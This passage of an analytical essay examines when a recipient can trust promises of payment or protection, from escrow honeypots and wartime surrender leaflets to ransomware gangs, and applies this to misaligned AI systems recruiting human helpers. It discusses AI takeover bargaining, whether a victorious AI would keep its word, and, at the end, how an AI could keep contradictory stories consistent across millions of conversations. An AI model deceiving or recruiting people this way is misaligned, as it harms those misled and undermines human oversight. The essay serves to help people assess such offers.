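Some contracts also have an administrator key, a secret code that lets its holder change the rules or withdraw the funds. The key has good uses, such as repairing mistakes, but its holder can also cancel the guarantee, so the recipient has to trust the holder as they would an ordinary escrow company. Researchers have also shown that smart contracts could be used to reward crimes, so there may be good reason to refuse a contract even if it works exactly as promised.

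### Contracts that trap their readers

Few recipients can read a smart contract well enough to find an administrator key or a hidden exit. Those who can read some code may fall for a "honeypot", a kind of scam that *The Art of The Scam* (2019) studies. A honeypot is a contract that appears to contain a mistake through which anyone could drain its funds. The creator puts some money in as bait. To exploit the apparent mistake, the victim has to send their own money, which the contract keeps for the creator.

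The researchers searched more than two million contracts on Ethereum and identified 690 honeypots and 240 victims. The creators had made over $90,000, or about $375 per victim. These sums are small, but the victims had looked at the code and thought they understood it.

*A Data Science Approach for Honeypot Detection in Ethereum* (2019) describes some of the tricks. Many people read contracts on Etherscan, a website that displays what is on the Ethereum blockchain. Some creators put a lot of blank space before the line that takes the money, to push it out of view in Etherscan's code window. Others used two variables that looked the same to a novice but were treated differently by the program.

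Etherscan lets a smart contract's creators prove that the code they published is the code that runs. This check doesn't show that the code is safe, and it doesn't cover other contracts that the code might call. A recipient who sees a contract marked "verified" could easily assume more than the check shows.

A sender offering payment for work could use a similar trick, publishing an escrow contract that looks sound to an amateur but contains one condition under which the money goes back to the sender. The recipient would be safer having an independent expert read the code, or using a well-known contract that many strangers have already relied on, though they would still need to check that the money is in that contract, not a lookalike.

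### When an AI makes the deposit

An AI system can't open a bank account because it isn't a legal person, but a blockchain account needs only a secret key, which a program can store. AI agents can therefore hold stablecoins, digital tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually one dollar each.

Technology companies have built tools for such payments. In 2025, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402, a standard that lets a website quote a price and a program pay it in stablecoins without registering first. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same year, uses signed "mandates" that record what a user has authorised an agent to buy. RentAHuman, a site where AI agents hire people, offers escrow.

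These tools make it easier for an AI to show that it can pay, but they don't make it keep a promise. Google's mandates rely on a user who backs the agent, and a misaligned AI acting on its own would not have one. Stablecoins also bring back a third party, because the issuers of the largest ones can freeze tokens at particular addresses. If an issuer learned that a contract held a rogue AI's money, the recipient might do the work and then find the tokens frozen.

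On the other hand, a smart contract could solve a problem that only AI promisors have. If a developer deletes or retrains the AI after it has made the deposit, the money stays locked and the rules don't change. Whether the recipient gets paid then depends on what the contract does if the promisor stops responding. In Schwartzbach's design, the contract treats a buyer that stops responding as having received the goods, so the recipient gets the money. In Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's, the price and both deposits stay locked forever, and the recipient loses $300 despite doing what they agreed to do.

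## Does a show of power make a promise of protection more believable?

Unlike money, protection can't be locked in a contract, so someone offered shelter from prosecutors or an army has to judge whether the promisor will be strong enough to provide it and will still want to. The promisor can demonstrate its strength, for example by breaking into a computer system on a date it announced beforehand. A weak promisor can't do this, so the demonstration is evidence of strength.

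But a show of power may also make the recipient doubt that the sender is willing to protect them. Suppose the recipient initially thinks there is a 30% chance that an unknown sender could protect them, and a 50% chance that it would if it could. Their estimate of the chance of protection is then 15%. A demonstration of power raises the first estimate to 90%. But the recipient also realises that nobody could punish such a strong sender for breaking its word, and lowers the second estimate to 10%. Their estimate of the chance of protection falls to 9%.

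Willingness need not fall this way. Once the recipient has acted, the promisor does at least as well by keeping its promise if

*m* ≤ *h* + *r*.

Here *m* is what the promisor would give up by keeping the promise, *h* is the value it places on keeping its word, and *r* is what it would lose if it broke the promise and others punished it or refused to deal with it again. Power tends to reduce *r*, because a strong party is harder to punish and needs less help. But power can also reduce *m*, since sheltering one person is a small job for a strong party but may ruin a weak one. A demonstration of strength is not direct evidence about *h*.

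### Safe-conduct passes

Armies have used surrender leaflets to promise protection to huge numbers of enemy soldiers at once. To accept, soldiers must give themselves up to people who have been trying to kill them. They get the promised food, medical care and journey home only after they have laid down their weapons, when they can no longer do anything about a broken promise.

The best-known example from the Second World War is the Allied *Passierschein*, or safe-conduct pass. According to Friedman's history of these leaflets, *The Allied "Passierschein"*, the Allies dropped almost 17 million copies of one version in August and September 1944 alone. The text, in German and English, called for the bearer to be disarmed, fed, given any medical attention he needed and taken out of danger, so it was an order to Allied troops as well as a promise to the German soldier. His most immediate worry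 was the nervous infantryman he would be walking towards, who had promised him nothing. The pass let him hold up an order from that infantryman's own commander.

*Some Psychological Lessons From Leaflet Propaganda in World War II* (Herz, 1949) explains how the Allies improved the pass by interviewing prisoners. Herz had been the chief leaflet writer at General Eisenhower's headquarters. By the sixth printing, his team had added Eisenhower's signature and then his printed name, because Germans couldn't read the handwriting. They also added a note that the English text was a translation of the German, which presumably reassured men who couldn't read the English they were about to hand to an American. Headquarters forbade field units to print their own passes, hoping Germans would treat the standard one as an official document.

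The promises were easy to copy. *The POW Will Safely Return!* (Lloydlangston and Lo, 2008) compared six Allied and six German surrender leaflets held by the Canadian War Museum. Both sides promised to respect the Geneva Convention and send prisoners home safely, and both used photographs of contented prisoners and quotations from them. One German leaflet listed prisoners of war on one side and 33 dead soldiers on the other. Lloydlangston and Lo could match 31 of the 33 names to war graves records. The Germans were therefore accurate on a point that someone could check, but the matches showed only that they had the names and were not evidence of how they treated prisoners.

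According to Time, the passes annoyed German field commanders, who were trying to keep wavering soldiers in line. German aircraft responded by dropping a mock pass on Allied positions. It parodied the promise of decent treatment by having its bearer declare that he wished to spend ten years in captivity and return home "a broken old man".

German soldiers could doubt that promise even when it was true. One Allied leaflet showed a Canadian camp in a former hotel, with a camp orchestra and prisoners playing billiards. Herz's team tested it on German prisoners at Aversa in Italy. Many of these men said they would have surrendered earlier if they had known how well Aversa would treat them, but they refused to believe the pictures, and the team threw away the whole shipment. Germans also laughed at the true claim that prisoners in America got eggs for breakfast. They had no reason to doubt that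 the United States could afford eggs. Like the overpaid jobs that made people imagine smuggling, the promise was hard to believe because it was so generous.

Herz's team did better with a leaflet that first admitted that being a prisoner of war was no fun, then argued that it was better than being dead. Even the standard pass may have promised too much. Friedman describes a German major, captured in February 1945, who called the pass the most effective Allied leaflet he had seen. The major said that if captivity was really that good, surrendering was much better than fighting on, but he had not surrendered voluntarily himself.

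A promisor that announces a show of power and then fails risks losing its reputation for both strength and honesty. When the Allies landed at Anzio in January 1944, Herz's team used a leaflet to tell German soldiers elsewhere in Italy that a "battle of encirclement" was starting. The Germans contained the landing and gleefully reprinted the leaflet. Herz concluded that later victories might restore the enemy's fear of Allied weapons, but that telling the truth after a falsehood would not necessarily restore belief in Allied honesty.

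### Announcing a raid and carrying it out

In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition made predictions it could be almost certain of fulfilling. One leaflet, reproduced in *Gulf War Leaflets*, read, "The 16th Infantry Division of the Iraqi army will be bombed tomorrow." It showed a B-52 bomber and urged the soldiers to leave and save themselves. *Leaflets of Operation Desert Shield and Desert Storm* lists six divisions that the coalition targeted this way, generally with one leaflet before a raid and one after. It reports that three B-52s were assigned to the task.

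According to The Independent, the follow-up leaflet to the 7th Infantry Division read, "We kept our promise and bombed them yesterday." In it, the coalition warned of another raid the next day and invited the soldiers to accept its protection.

The leaflet used the raid as evidence that the coalition kept its promises. But the coalition wanted to bomb these divisions anyway, so carrying out the threat required almost no sacrifice. Feeding and guarding prisoners takes resources and brings less obvious benefits. A party that carries out threats it wanted to carry out anyway shows strength and accuracy, but it doesn't show that it will keep a promise when it has a reason to break it.

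The Iraqis could judge the coalition's intentions better from what it chose not to bomb. *Psychological Effects of U.S. Air Operations in Four Wars 1941-1991* (Hosmer 1996), a RAND study for the US Air Force, drew on interrogations of Iraqi prisoners and deserters. These soldiers had noticed that the aircraft mostly attacked tanks and artillery, and that the leaflets warned them to keep away from such equipment. This made them more willing to believe President Bush when he said that the United States had nothing against ordinary Iraqi soldiers. Hosmer estimates that 38 days of bombing before the ground attack killed about 5,000 of the Iraqi troops in the area, who numbered at most 400,000.

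Here a show of power did provide evidence of willingness, because only a party that could have killed many more people can show restraint by not doing so. The evidence was imperfect, because tanks and guns were more useful targets than the men beside them, and the coalition may have given up little by sparing those men.

A survey of about 250 Iraqi prisoners gives some idea of how far they believed what the coalition told them.

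| Medium | Reached | Believed | Influenced to surrender or desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflets | 98% | 88% | 70% |
| Radio | 58% | 46% | 34% |
| Loudspeakers | 34% | 18% | 16% |

If these are all shares of the whole sample, about nine in ten of those who saw leaflets believed them, compared with just over half of those who heard loudspeakers. But prisoners also trusted a deceptive source. They ranked "Voice of the Gulf", the coalition's radio station, which pretended to be a local Arab one, third for believability, just behind the BBC and Radio Monte Carlo.

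The survey has serious limits. Hosmer warns that it over-represents front-line infantry, who received the most leaflets. It also covers only prisoners held by the coalition, so it leaves out anyone who read a leaflet, disbelieved it and escaped or died. The prisoners depended for food on the army that was questioning them, which may have influenced their answers.

The soldiers' actions are harder to interpret than their statements. *PSYOP in Desert Shield Storm and Urban Freedom* credits coalition messages with persuading about 44% of the Iraqi army to desert and more than 87,000 soldiers to surrender. Hosmer is more careful. When leaflets urging desertion gave a destination, it was Saudi Arabia, where the coalition promised a welcome. Only several thousand Iraqis went there before the ground attack, while perhaps 160,000 went home. Most deserters therefore fled the danger the coalition had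 announced but did not accept the protection it had offered.

Iraqi soldiers who didn't cross the border may have believed the coalition's offer and still had good reasons to refuse it. There were minefields and Iraqi patrols along the border, and the Iraqi government threatened to detain the relatives of anyone who crossed. But Hosmer also reports that some men stayed because they didn't know how the coalition would treat them. Once coalition troops reached the Iraqi positions, about 85,000 soldiers surrendered within 100 hours.

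The bombing made staying so dangerous that even a fairly doubtful promise was enough to justify surrendering. A soldier who expects a 40% chance of dying in his trench, and who cares only about surviving, should surrender even to an enemy that he thinks kills one prisoner in three.

Comparing wars supports this reading. In seven weeks, the coalition dropped about 29 million leaflets on the Iraqis. Over similar periods, the United States and its allies dropped close to 90 million in Korea and 670 million in Vietnam, and Hosmer judges that they did a competent job of assuring enemy soldiers of good treatment in both wars. Yet few of North Vietnam's regular troops surrendered, and in Korea mass surrenders stopped after 1951, although most of the leaflets came later. Troops gave up in large numbers when they had suffered sustained attack, lacked food and then faced a ground offensive. ARSOF History's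 *Cease Resistance* describes sceptics who go further and credit such surrenders to American firepower alone, although many prisoners said leaflets had influenced them.

A stranger whose power does not threaten the recipient can't count on this effect. The stranger may prove that it is formidable by showing that it can disable a power station, but the recipient can still safely ignore its offer of protection. If the stranger threatens to use that power against the recipient, the offer becomes extortion.

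### What a ransomware gang can prove

Online extortion gangs make promises to people they have just harmed. In a typical ransomware attack, a gang copies an organisation's files, encrypts the originals and demands cryptocurrency. In return, it promises a key to unlock the files and says it will delete the stolen copies instead of publishing them.

Ransomware gangs often decrypt a file or two for free. This is good evidence that they can recover the data, because an impostor or a gang that had destroyed the data couldn't do it. But it doesn't prove that the gang will send the key after being paid, or that the key will work on every file. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports officials' warnings that sloppy coding can make a key ineffective.

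The gang does have some reason to send the key, though. Sending it takes almost no effort, so *m* is tiny. Victims find out quickly whether the key works, and if word spread that a gang took the money and sent nothing, later victims would have less reason to pay. The gang's main temptation is to demand a second payment before sending the key.

A promise to delete the files is different because the victim can't observe whether the gang has kept a copy. Nobody doubts that the gang can delete them, but keeping a copy lets it sell the data or threaten the victim again. A video of someone deleting a folder shows only that one folder is gone. Because a broken promise is unlikely to be discovered, *r* is close to zero and the promise is cheap talk.

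British police got a rare chance to check such promises when they investigated LockBit, a gang that supplied ransomware to a network of hackers who attacked thousands of victims. In February 2024, the National Crime Agency announced in *International investigation disrupts the world's most harmful cyber crime group* that it had infiltrated LockBit and taken control of its systems. Some of the data on them belonged to victims who had paid. The agency later reported in *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* that LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after payment.

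The agency wants victims to stop paying, so it had a motive to publicise this, but it had also seized the files. According to the headline of *Did LockBit really delete your data if you paid them?* (2024), not even the affiliates knew. If so, some of the people who promised deletion may have been sincere, but that made no difference because somebody else controlled the files. Someone dealing with one copy of an AI system would face the same difficulty if other copies could act without it.

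LockBit cared about its reputation when outsiders could see what it did. After an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, the gang apologised publicly and gave the hospital a free decryption key, which the hospital could test. It also announced that it had expelled the attacker, but nobody outside the gang could check this. The National Crime Agency found that the affiliate had in fact stayed until the police operation, built 127 more attacks and taken part in 50 negotiations with victims.

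Some promises of protection are like the promise of a decryption key, because the recipient can tell whether they have been kept. A recipient hidden in a safe house knows whether they are still safe, and others may find out if they are not. A promise never to reveal what the recipient did is more like a promise to delete data, which the recipient cannot check. A sender that proved its power by quoting the recipient's private messages would make this problem worse, because the recipient would also have to trust it not to use those messages.

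### Promises that fall due after victory

LockBit always needed its next victim to believe its promises. A party that expects to win outright may soon not need anyone, so its promises of reward after the victory are harder to believe.

A king's power could make his promise to repay a loan less believable, because lenders could not easily punish him for breaking it. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast studied England before and after the revolution of 1688. Earlier in the century, the Crown had forced subjects to lend to it and had sometimes repaid them late or not at all, so people were reluctant to lend. After 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and had shown that it could help to remove a king who overstepped. The government's debt rose from about £1 million to almost £17 million in nine years. The government wanted so much money because it was at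 war with France, but North and Weingast argue that people were willing to lend it because the Crown could no longer refuse to repay its debts whenever it chose.

The Crown thus gained credit by giving up power rather than displaying it. This worked because lenders could see that another body could hold the king to his word.

A powerful party can't achieve the same result just by signing a contract. Daron Acemoglu explains why in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). Suppose a ruler gains $10 million a year from policies that cost the citizens $50 million. Both sides would be better off if the citizens paid the ruler $20 million a year to stop. But courts enforce contracts with the power of the state, which the ruler controls, so the ruler could take the money and continue as before. If the ruler gave up power first, the citizens would have no reason to keep paying.

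Goldstein applies similar reasoning to AI systems whose power is growing. In the model he uses, two sides can fight over a pot of resources or agree to divide it, and fighting destroys part of the pot. Suppose the pot is worth 100, a war would destroy 20, and the AI has a 30% chance of winning today. Humanity would get 56 on average from fighting (70% of 80) and the AI would get 24. A deal that gives humanity 65 and the AI 35 is better for both.

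Now suppose the AI's chance of winning will later rise to 90%. Humanity could then expect only 8 from a war, so the AI could cut humanity's share from 65 to 9 and humanity would still accept. People who foresee this won't value the original promise at 65. They may prefer to fight now for an expected 56, although war leaves less to share.

Goldstein cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational parties may still be able to bargain when power shifts gradually, because they can revise the terms a little at a time, much as a promisor and a recipient can split a reward into instalments. A sudden shift removes that option. Goldstein thinks AI could produce such shifts, because AI systems sometimes gain new abilities abruptly and may speed up their own improvement.

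Sometimes the bargain itself shifts power. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights, which Israel captured in 1967. Whoever held the high ground had a military advantage, so any deal about who controlled it would also have changed the balance of power between the two sides. He expects the same difficulty if people bargain with AI systems over off-switches or over whether the systems may improve themselves.

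Someone who receives a recruitment offer would face a small version of this. If they rent servers to a misaligned AI in return for protection later, their help makes the AI less dependent on them. One person's help may barely matter, but then the AI would also lose little by breaking its promise to them.

### Would an AI that had won keep its word?

The essay on the *If Anyone Builds It* website argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not keep its promises. In the terms used here, both *h* and *r* would be about zero, because nobody could punish such an AI and it would be unlikely to value honour for its own sake. The essay attributes human honour to a peculiarity of our evolution. The benefits of a good reputation come in the distant future, and natural selection could more easily give people a general dislike of cheating than make them keep their word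 only when it would benefit them. Developers produce AI systems by a different process, which the essay doubts would lead to the same general dislike.

The essay adds that humans often stop keeping their word once they become much stronger than the other side. European colonists broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. The East India Company offered to make Mir Jafar, a military commander, the ruler of Bengal, but the Company was soon effectively in charge. According to the essay's footnotes, however, some European groups mostly kept their agreements, and many rulers generously rewarded even foreign supporters. Victors have therefore varied a lot in how well they kept their promises.

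One reply is that keeping the promise might cost a victor very little. Paying $1 million each to a million helpers would cost $1 trillion, less than 1% of the world's annual economic output. The essay is mainly about a much larger promise, to give humanity a significant share of the universe's resources, but it also claims that a superintelligence would not give up even a small amount for nothing. That follows if *h* and *r* are both exactly zero. If either is even slightly positive, a small enough promise is worth keeping, so the argument is weaker against a modest promise to a few helpers than against a large one to everybody.

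A recipient can partly judge beforehand how much an AI would give up by keeping its promise, by comparing what it has promised with what it would control if it won. But the recipient can't check whether the AI's plans would make it give up much more. If an AI wanted to cover the Earth's farmland with computers, protecting one helper would mean preserving food, clean air and probably other people for that helper to live among. Money would also be worthless to the helper if there were nowhere left to spend it.

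Another reply is that an AI that had defeated one government might still need to make deals with other governments, human allies or rival AI systems, and they would notice how it had treated its helpers. A recipient can see whether such parties exist today, but it is much harder to know whether they will still matter after the AI has won, or whether they will care how it treated its helpers. The colonial powers continued to deal with one another after breaking treaties with Native Americans. Rival AI systems might likewise conclude that the victor's betrayal of a human doesn't predict how it would treat them.

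*Making deals with early schemers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a reason for an AI to keep some bargains, which is that the AI gains a stake in a future that humans control. This incentive makes sense for an AI that expects to remain weaker than humanity. But it disappears if the AI wins, which is when the AI would have to keep a promise to protect people after its victory.

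The remaining reply is that an AI might value keeping its word. Redwood Research's essay is mostly about whether an AI would believe promises made by humans, but it also suggests that some misaligned AIs might prefer deals to aggression partly on principle, and that others might have wants that are easy to satisfy. An AI with such wants would gain little by breaking a promise, so even a weak preference for honesty could be enough to make it keep its word.

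The *If Anyone Builds It* essay doesn't rule this out entirely, but it expects any such preference to take a strange form once the AI became much more capable. The AI might, for example, keep a promise in a way its helpers would not recognise. The essay also regards the later AI as effectively a different person from the one that made the promise. It might feel no more bound by that promise than most adults feel by what they promised at age four. An exactly worded promise would protect a recipient somewhat better than a vague one because it leaves less room for reinterpretation.

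How much a victorious AI values its word is harder for a recipient to check than anything else that could make it keep its promise. A record of kept promises isn't enough evidence, because an AI that still needs help has good reason to keep them even if it doesn't value its word. People would have to know how a more powerful version of the AI would decide once it no longer needed help.

Computer programs can sometimes do this for one another. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the essay's authors work, designed FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma. It reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate, even when their code is different. Each has a reason to be trustworthy because the other can check whether it is.

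A human recipient can't read an AI in this way, and the AI would know that. If the recipient would have helped a dishonest AI just as readily, the AI gained nothing by being honest, so it has no reason of this kind to keep its promise afterwards. The AI could offer tools that supposedly reveal its intentions, but the recipient would have to take its word that the tools worked.

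## What changes when the same promise is made privately to millions?

An email costs almost nothing to copy, so a sender that offers one person $1,000 for a $200 task can make the same offer to ten million people. Each recipient sees only their own message and doesn't know how many others got one, what it promised them, or whether the sender paid. Sending promises privately at this scale makes it cheaper for a cheat to look honest, and can leave even a well-meaning sender unable to pay everyone.

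### A display shared by ten million people

Suppose the sender spends $10 million on something everyone can see, such as a satellite launch. A sender that plans to break its promise gains at most $1,500 from each recipient who does the task. If it has written to 1,000 people, the display costs $10,000 per recipient, so it would lose money even if all of them did the task. If it has written to ten million people, the display costs $1 per recipient, and it breaks even once 6,667 of them do the task.

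An advance doesn't get cheaper this way, because the sender has to pay it again for every person. The table shows how many recipients must do the task before a cheat recovers the cost of the display, or of a $100 advance to everyone.

| Recipients | Display cost per recipient | Needed to recover the display | Needed to recover the advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10,000 | more than all of them | 1 in 15 |
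| 10,000 | $1,000 | 2 in 3 | 1 in 15 |
| 1,000,000 | $10 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 15 |
| 10,000,000 | $1 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 15 |

As with an expensive website, a cheat can afford the display more easily than an honest sender, which needs three times as many people to respond before it breaks even. At a large scale, the display no longer deters cheats. A graduate can also show the same degree to a hundred employers but can usually take only one job, whereas a sender can profit from every recipient who is impressed.

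Recipients can't easily correct for this. To work out what the display cost per person, they would have to know how many people the sender wrote to, and only the sender knows that.

A display of ability stays more convincing at this scale, because a single break-in can prove the sender's skill to ten million people. But it doesn't show that the sender could protect them all at once.

Personal attention used to require more human time as the number of recipients grew. Giving ten million people even half an hour each, as a task scam's "trainer" gives a victim, would take humans five million hours, or about 2,500 working years. An AI system doesn't face this limit, so a long, patient exchange is now much weaker evidence that the sender values the person it is writing to.

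### One account and $10 billion of promises

Promises of $1,000 to ten million people add up to $10 billion. A sender with $50 million in one account can show that account to each person, who will see 50,000 times what the sender owes them.

The money would cover only 50,000 people. Suppose the sender is willing to pay people in random order until the money runs out. If 100,000 people do the task, each has a 50% chance of payment. If 250,000 do, only 2.5% of those who got the email, the chance is 20%, which is just enough to make the $200 task worthwhile. If more than that would do it, recipients should refuse even if they are certain the sender is willing to pay. The sender could pay more people if the finished tasks brought in cash, but not if they brought in something like computer access.

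Cryptocurrency exchanges have a similar problem, because customers can't see what an exchange owes everybody else. Since FTX and other exchanges collapsed, several exchanges have published a "proof of reserves", which lists the blockchain addresses that hold their coins so that anyone can look up the balances. According to *Assessing the Solvency of Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2023), an exchange should also prove that it controls the secret keys to those addresses, since it could otherwise list addresses that belong to someone else.

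Even then, the exchange has shown only what it holds. To check that it is solvent, customers also need a proof of liabilities, which shows what it owes. One common method uses a Merkle tree. The exchange computes a hash from each customer's balance, then keeps combining the hashes in pairs until one is left, which it publishes. Customers can then check that the published hash includes their own balance.

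The check is awkward for ordinary people, and outsiders can't use the final hash to add up the debts themselves. *LPOR* (Kim, Bator and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing the debts in standard pieces under coded labels. A customer with 3.12 bitcoin would find three pieces of 1, one of 0.1 and two of 0.01. Anyone could add up the list, and no piece could be negative, so the exchange couldn't use fake negative balances to shrink the total.

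An exchange can still leave customers off the list. If it omits *k* people and each checks with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of them notices is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

If a list of ten million customers leaves out 100 people, the chance that at least one of them checks and finds the omission is about 1% if one customer in 10,000 checks, 63% if one in 100 does, and 99% if one in 20 does. Kim and colleagues expect their simpler list to raise the share of customers who check by this much, but they assumed these rates and did not measure them.

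Suppose a promisor has $50 million but owes $1,000 to each of 10 million people. To appear able to pay, it would have to leave 9.95 million of them off its list of debts. If only one in 10,000 of those people checked, about 995 would find themselves missing, so a fraud this large is very hard to hide from everyone. But each of the 995 would learn only that the list is wrong, and would have to find a way to tell the others. The promisor could also send each person a different list that includes them, unless recipients can confirm that they all have the same one.

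Timing is another weakness. A sender could borrow the $50 million for an afternoon, and no single snapshot, including Kim and colleagues' method, would reveal it. PCAOB's *Investor Advisory* (2023), written by staff at the American regulator of auditors, warns that reserve reports are not audits, probably ignore both liabilities and borrowed assets, and offer no assurance about what happens to the assets afterwards. This matters even more for an open offer, because the debts grow as people act. The sender may be able to pay the 40,000 people it owes on Monday but not the 400,000 it owes a week later. Locking up a separate $1,000 for each recipient would solve this, but the sender would then need the full $10 billion.

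### Who hears about a default?

If a promisor cheats one of a million recipients, losing that person's future help hardly hurts it. Punishment is a serious threat only if other people hear about the broken promise and also refuse to deal with the promisor.

A much-studied example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from North Africa, Sicily and Spain who traded across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Old Cairo might send goods to an agent in Palermo, who could sell them, report a lower price and keep the difference. The economic historian Avner Greif (2012) argues in *The Maghribi traders* that agents stayed honest mainly because a trader who cheated one member of the group would lose business with the others. In Greif's model, self-interest is enough to make merchants join the boycott, because an agent whom others already shun has less to lose by cheating again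 and must be paid more to stay honest.

The evidence comes mostly from letters in the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom for discarded writings. In one case, people accused Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, of embezzling a Maghribi's money. According to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with Abūn, who complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive letters from him.

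Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) reject Greif's account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*. They point out that the traders formed legal partnerships and took disputes to Jewish and Muslim courts, and that the authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. They argue that none of his examples shows that a group-wide boycott existed.

Greif replied case by case. The "court" in the translation of Abūn's letter was a *majlis*, a word for almost any place where people gathered. In all the sources the critics cited, Greif also counted only four disputes between merchants and agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts.

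The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Greif accepts that the Maghribis used courts for various purposes, and in a later version of their article Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts. Jessica Goldberg's 2012 book on these merchants describes them using both gossip and the law. Greif quotes her finding that Abūn eventually cleared his name but had little success in rebuilding his network. So there is good evidence that traders lost business when bad news about them spread, and that it could hurt them even after they had answered the charge. It is much less clear that a whole community could keep its members honest without courts, which is what recipients of an anonymous offer would have to do.

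A promise is harder to make believable when it is made to more people. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a chapter by Greif, studies medieval rulers who promised to protect foreign merchants. A ruler could keep this promise to some merchants and rob others. As trade grew, the ruler came to care less about any one merchant's future taxes than about the goods available to seize.

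The same arithmetic applies to the sender of the email. Suppose it owes each recipient $1,000 and expects $450 of profit from each one's future work. If it cheats one recipient, it gains $550 if only that person stops working for it, but loses $350 if two others also leave.

But even a perfect boycott may not stop the sender from cheating everyone. If all the recipients quit as soon as the sender cheats anyone, the sender loses $450 per recipient, however many it cheats. Cheating fewer than 45% of them would therefore lose it money, but cheating everyone would save it $1,000 per recipient, more than the $450 it would lose. Collective punishment works best when the debts fall due at different times, so that the sender never owes everyone at once.

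Boycotts are also hard to maintain, though some succeed. Around 1050, the ruler of Sicily raised the tariff on the Maghribis' goods from 5% to 10%. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and he gave way after a year. But when most merchants stay away, those who remain become more valuable to the ruler, so he has good reason to treat them well. Greif argues that merchants therefore needed guilds, which could announce a boycott and punish members who broke it. Rival guilds often traded in the same port, however, which would have made a complete boycott harder to organise.

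Recipients of a private offer have no guild and don't know each other's names. The sender can make this worse by varying the terms. If it promises one person $1,000 by March, another $800 by June and a third "protection when it becomes necessary", it can answer any complaint by saying the terms were different or the person didn't finish the work. Greif notes a similar problem among medieval merchants, who often disagreed about what counted as a violation.

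A sender can also pay only the people whom others are most likely to hear from. Suppose the sender promises $1,000 each for a task, 100,000 people do it, and only the 1,000 with the largest online followings are paid. This costs the sender $1 million and saves $99 million. If each of the 1,000 tells 500 other recipients, half a million people will hear truthfully that a stranger paid as promised. An ordinary recipient's chance of being paid is close to zero, but everyone they have heard from got the money. The 99,000 who were cheated may say nothing, especially if the task broke the law or their employment contract.

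### Promises that cost nothing if people believe them

A promisor can sometimes make offers to a group that get it what it wants while it keeps its word to everyone and pays nobody. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó showed in *Bribing Voters* (2007) how an outsider can do this to a committee.

Suppose five board members are voting on a proposal that needs three yes votes to pass and would cost each of them $10,000 if it did. Left alone, they will vote no. An outsider who wants the proposal to pass promises to pay each member $10,001 if they vote yes and their vote is decisive, meaning that exactly two others also voted yes, and nothing otherwise. The table shows what one member can expect.

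| Other members voting yes | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | +$1 |
| 3 or 4 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |

Voting yes is never worse than voting no, and in one case it is $1 better. All five members can work this out, so they all vote yes and the proposal passes. No single vote was decisive, so the outsider owes nothing, while the members have lost $50,000 between them. If one person had decided alone, the outsider would have had to pay that person at least $10,000.

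Adding $1 for any yes vote costs $5 in total and makes voting yes strictly better in every case. Talking to each other then doesn't help the members, because anyone who agrees to vote no still gains by voting yes.

The scheme works only if members believe the offer. If exactly three members voted yes, the outsider would owe $30,003 after getting the decision it wanted, so it would have a strong incentive to default. Members who expect this will ignore the offer, and voting no becomes the safe choice again. Dal Bó assumes that the outsider can commit itself, for example because it is a large company that will deal with many committees over the years, but an unknown sender can't rely on that assumption.

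The outsider may not need members to be confident that it would pay, though. If they see only a 10% chance, it can promise each of them a little over $100,000 instead. The larger promise costs nothing extra as long as everyone votes yes, although members may find it harder to believe.

It helps the outsider to look rich. In an earlier version of the paper, Dal Bó considers three committee members who ignore any offers that add up to more than the outsider stands to gain. The outsider can still win at almost no cost if its gain exceeds the combined losses of two members, so it has to look able to buy a majority even though it won't need to pay for one. Because it never spends the money, it can show the same account to a thousand committees at once. If they all vote as it asks, it will have a spotless record without ever having paid a debt, so nobody could tell from that record what it would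 do if it owed someone money.

Secret ballots defeat the scheme because the outsider can't tell who voted yes. It can still promise to pay members if the proposal passes, but Dal Bó shows that it must then fully compensate a majority, which costs just over $30,000 for the five-member board. An outsider that values the proposal more than that may still buy its passage. If the exact count is published, complicated offers based on the number of yes votes can sometimes work at little cost in committees of more than three, but the outsider has to make them publicly and the result is less reliable.

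Members can also protect themselves by binding each other. They could sign a contract that fines anyone who votes yes, and the outsider would then have to cover the fines as well. Or they could first vote secretly on whether to require unanimity. Under unanimity every yes vote is decisive, so the outsider has to compensate all five members.

The outsider may then try to block the change of rule. If the change needs all five votes, the outsider can block it, and get its proposal through, by paying one member $10,000 in compensation. If the change needs three votes, blocking it costs $30,000. If any one member can force the change, blocking it costs $50,000, but then any member can also veto any proposal they dislike.

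Private offers make it easy to lie to each member of a group about the others. People who think their own vote won't change the outcome will sell it for less, so a buyer can gain by claiming to have already bought the other votes. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, a theoretical paper, discusses the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who appears from a witness's testimony to have tried this with jurors.

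The method is less useful when people need compensation for the act itself. If each of the five members would need $500 to overcome a troubled conscience about voting yes, the outsider must pay $2,500 whether or not any vote is decisive. The promisor would likewise have to cover the $200 that the emailed task costs each recipient. The method also fails when the promisor needs everyone's silence. Any one person can reveal a secret, so each person's silence is decisive, as in a vote that must be unanimous, and the promisor will owe money to all of them.

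### Millions of conversations and one leak

A human organisation that made ten million different promises would need a large staff, some of whom would forget what they had promised, contradict each other or go to the press. An AI system could check its record of a conversation before each reply. It could tell one person that it wanted only money and another that it wanted to prevent a war, and keep each story consistent for months.

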